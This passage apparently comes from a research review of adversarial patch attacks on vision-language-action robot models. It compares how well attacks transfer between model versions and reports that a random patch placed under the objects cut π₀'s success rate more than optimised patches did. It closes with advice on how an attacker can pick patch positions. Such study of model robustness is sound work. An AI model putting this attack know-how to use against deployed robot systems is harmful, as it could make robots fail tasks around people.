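OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, while π₀ has a different design and different training data. Transfer can fail even between closely related models. The success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack fell from 48% to 18% between two versions of MolmoAct, and from 33% to 9% between two versions of InstructVLA.

The random patch in Liu and colleagues' tests cut π₀'s success rate from 93.0% to 76.3%, doing more damage than Lu and colleagues' optimised patches in the last row. The random patch lay directly under the objects, while Lu and colleagues kept theirs away from them. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including patch size, but an attacker who has to rely on transfer may gain more from choosing a better position, which takes almost no computation, than from additional passes.
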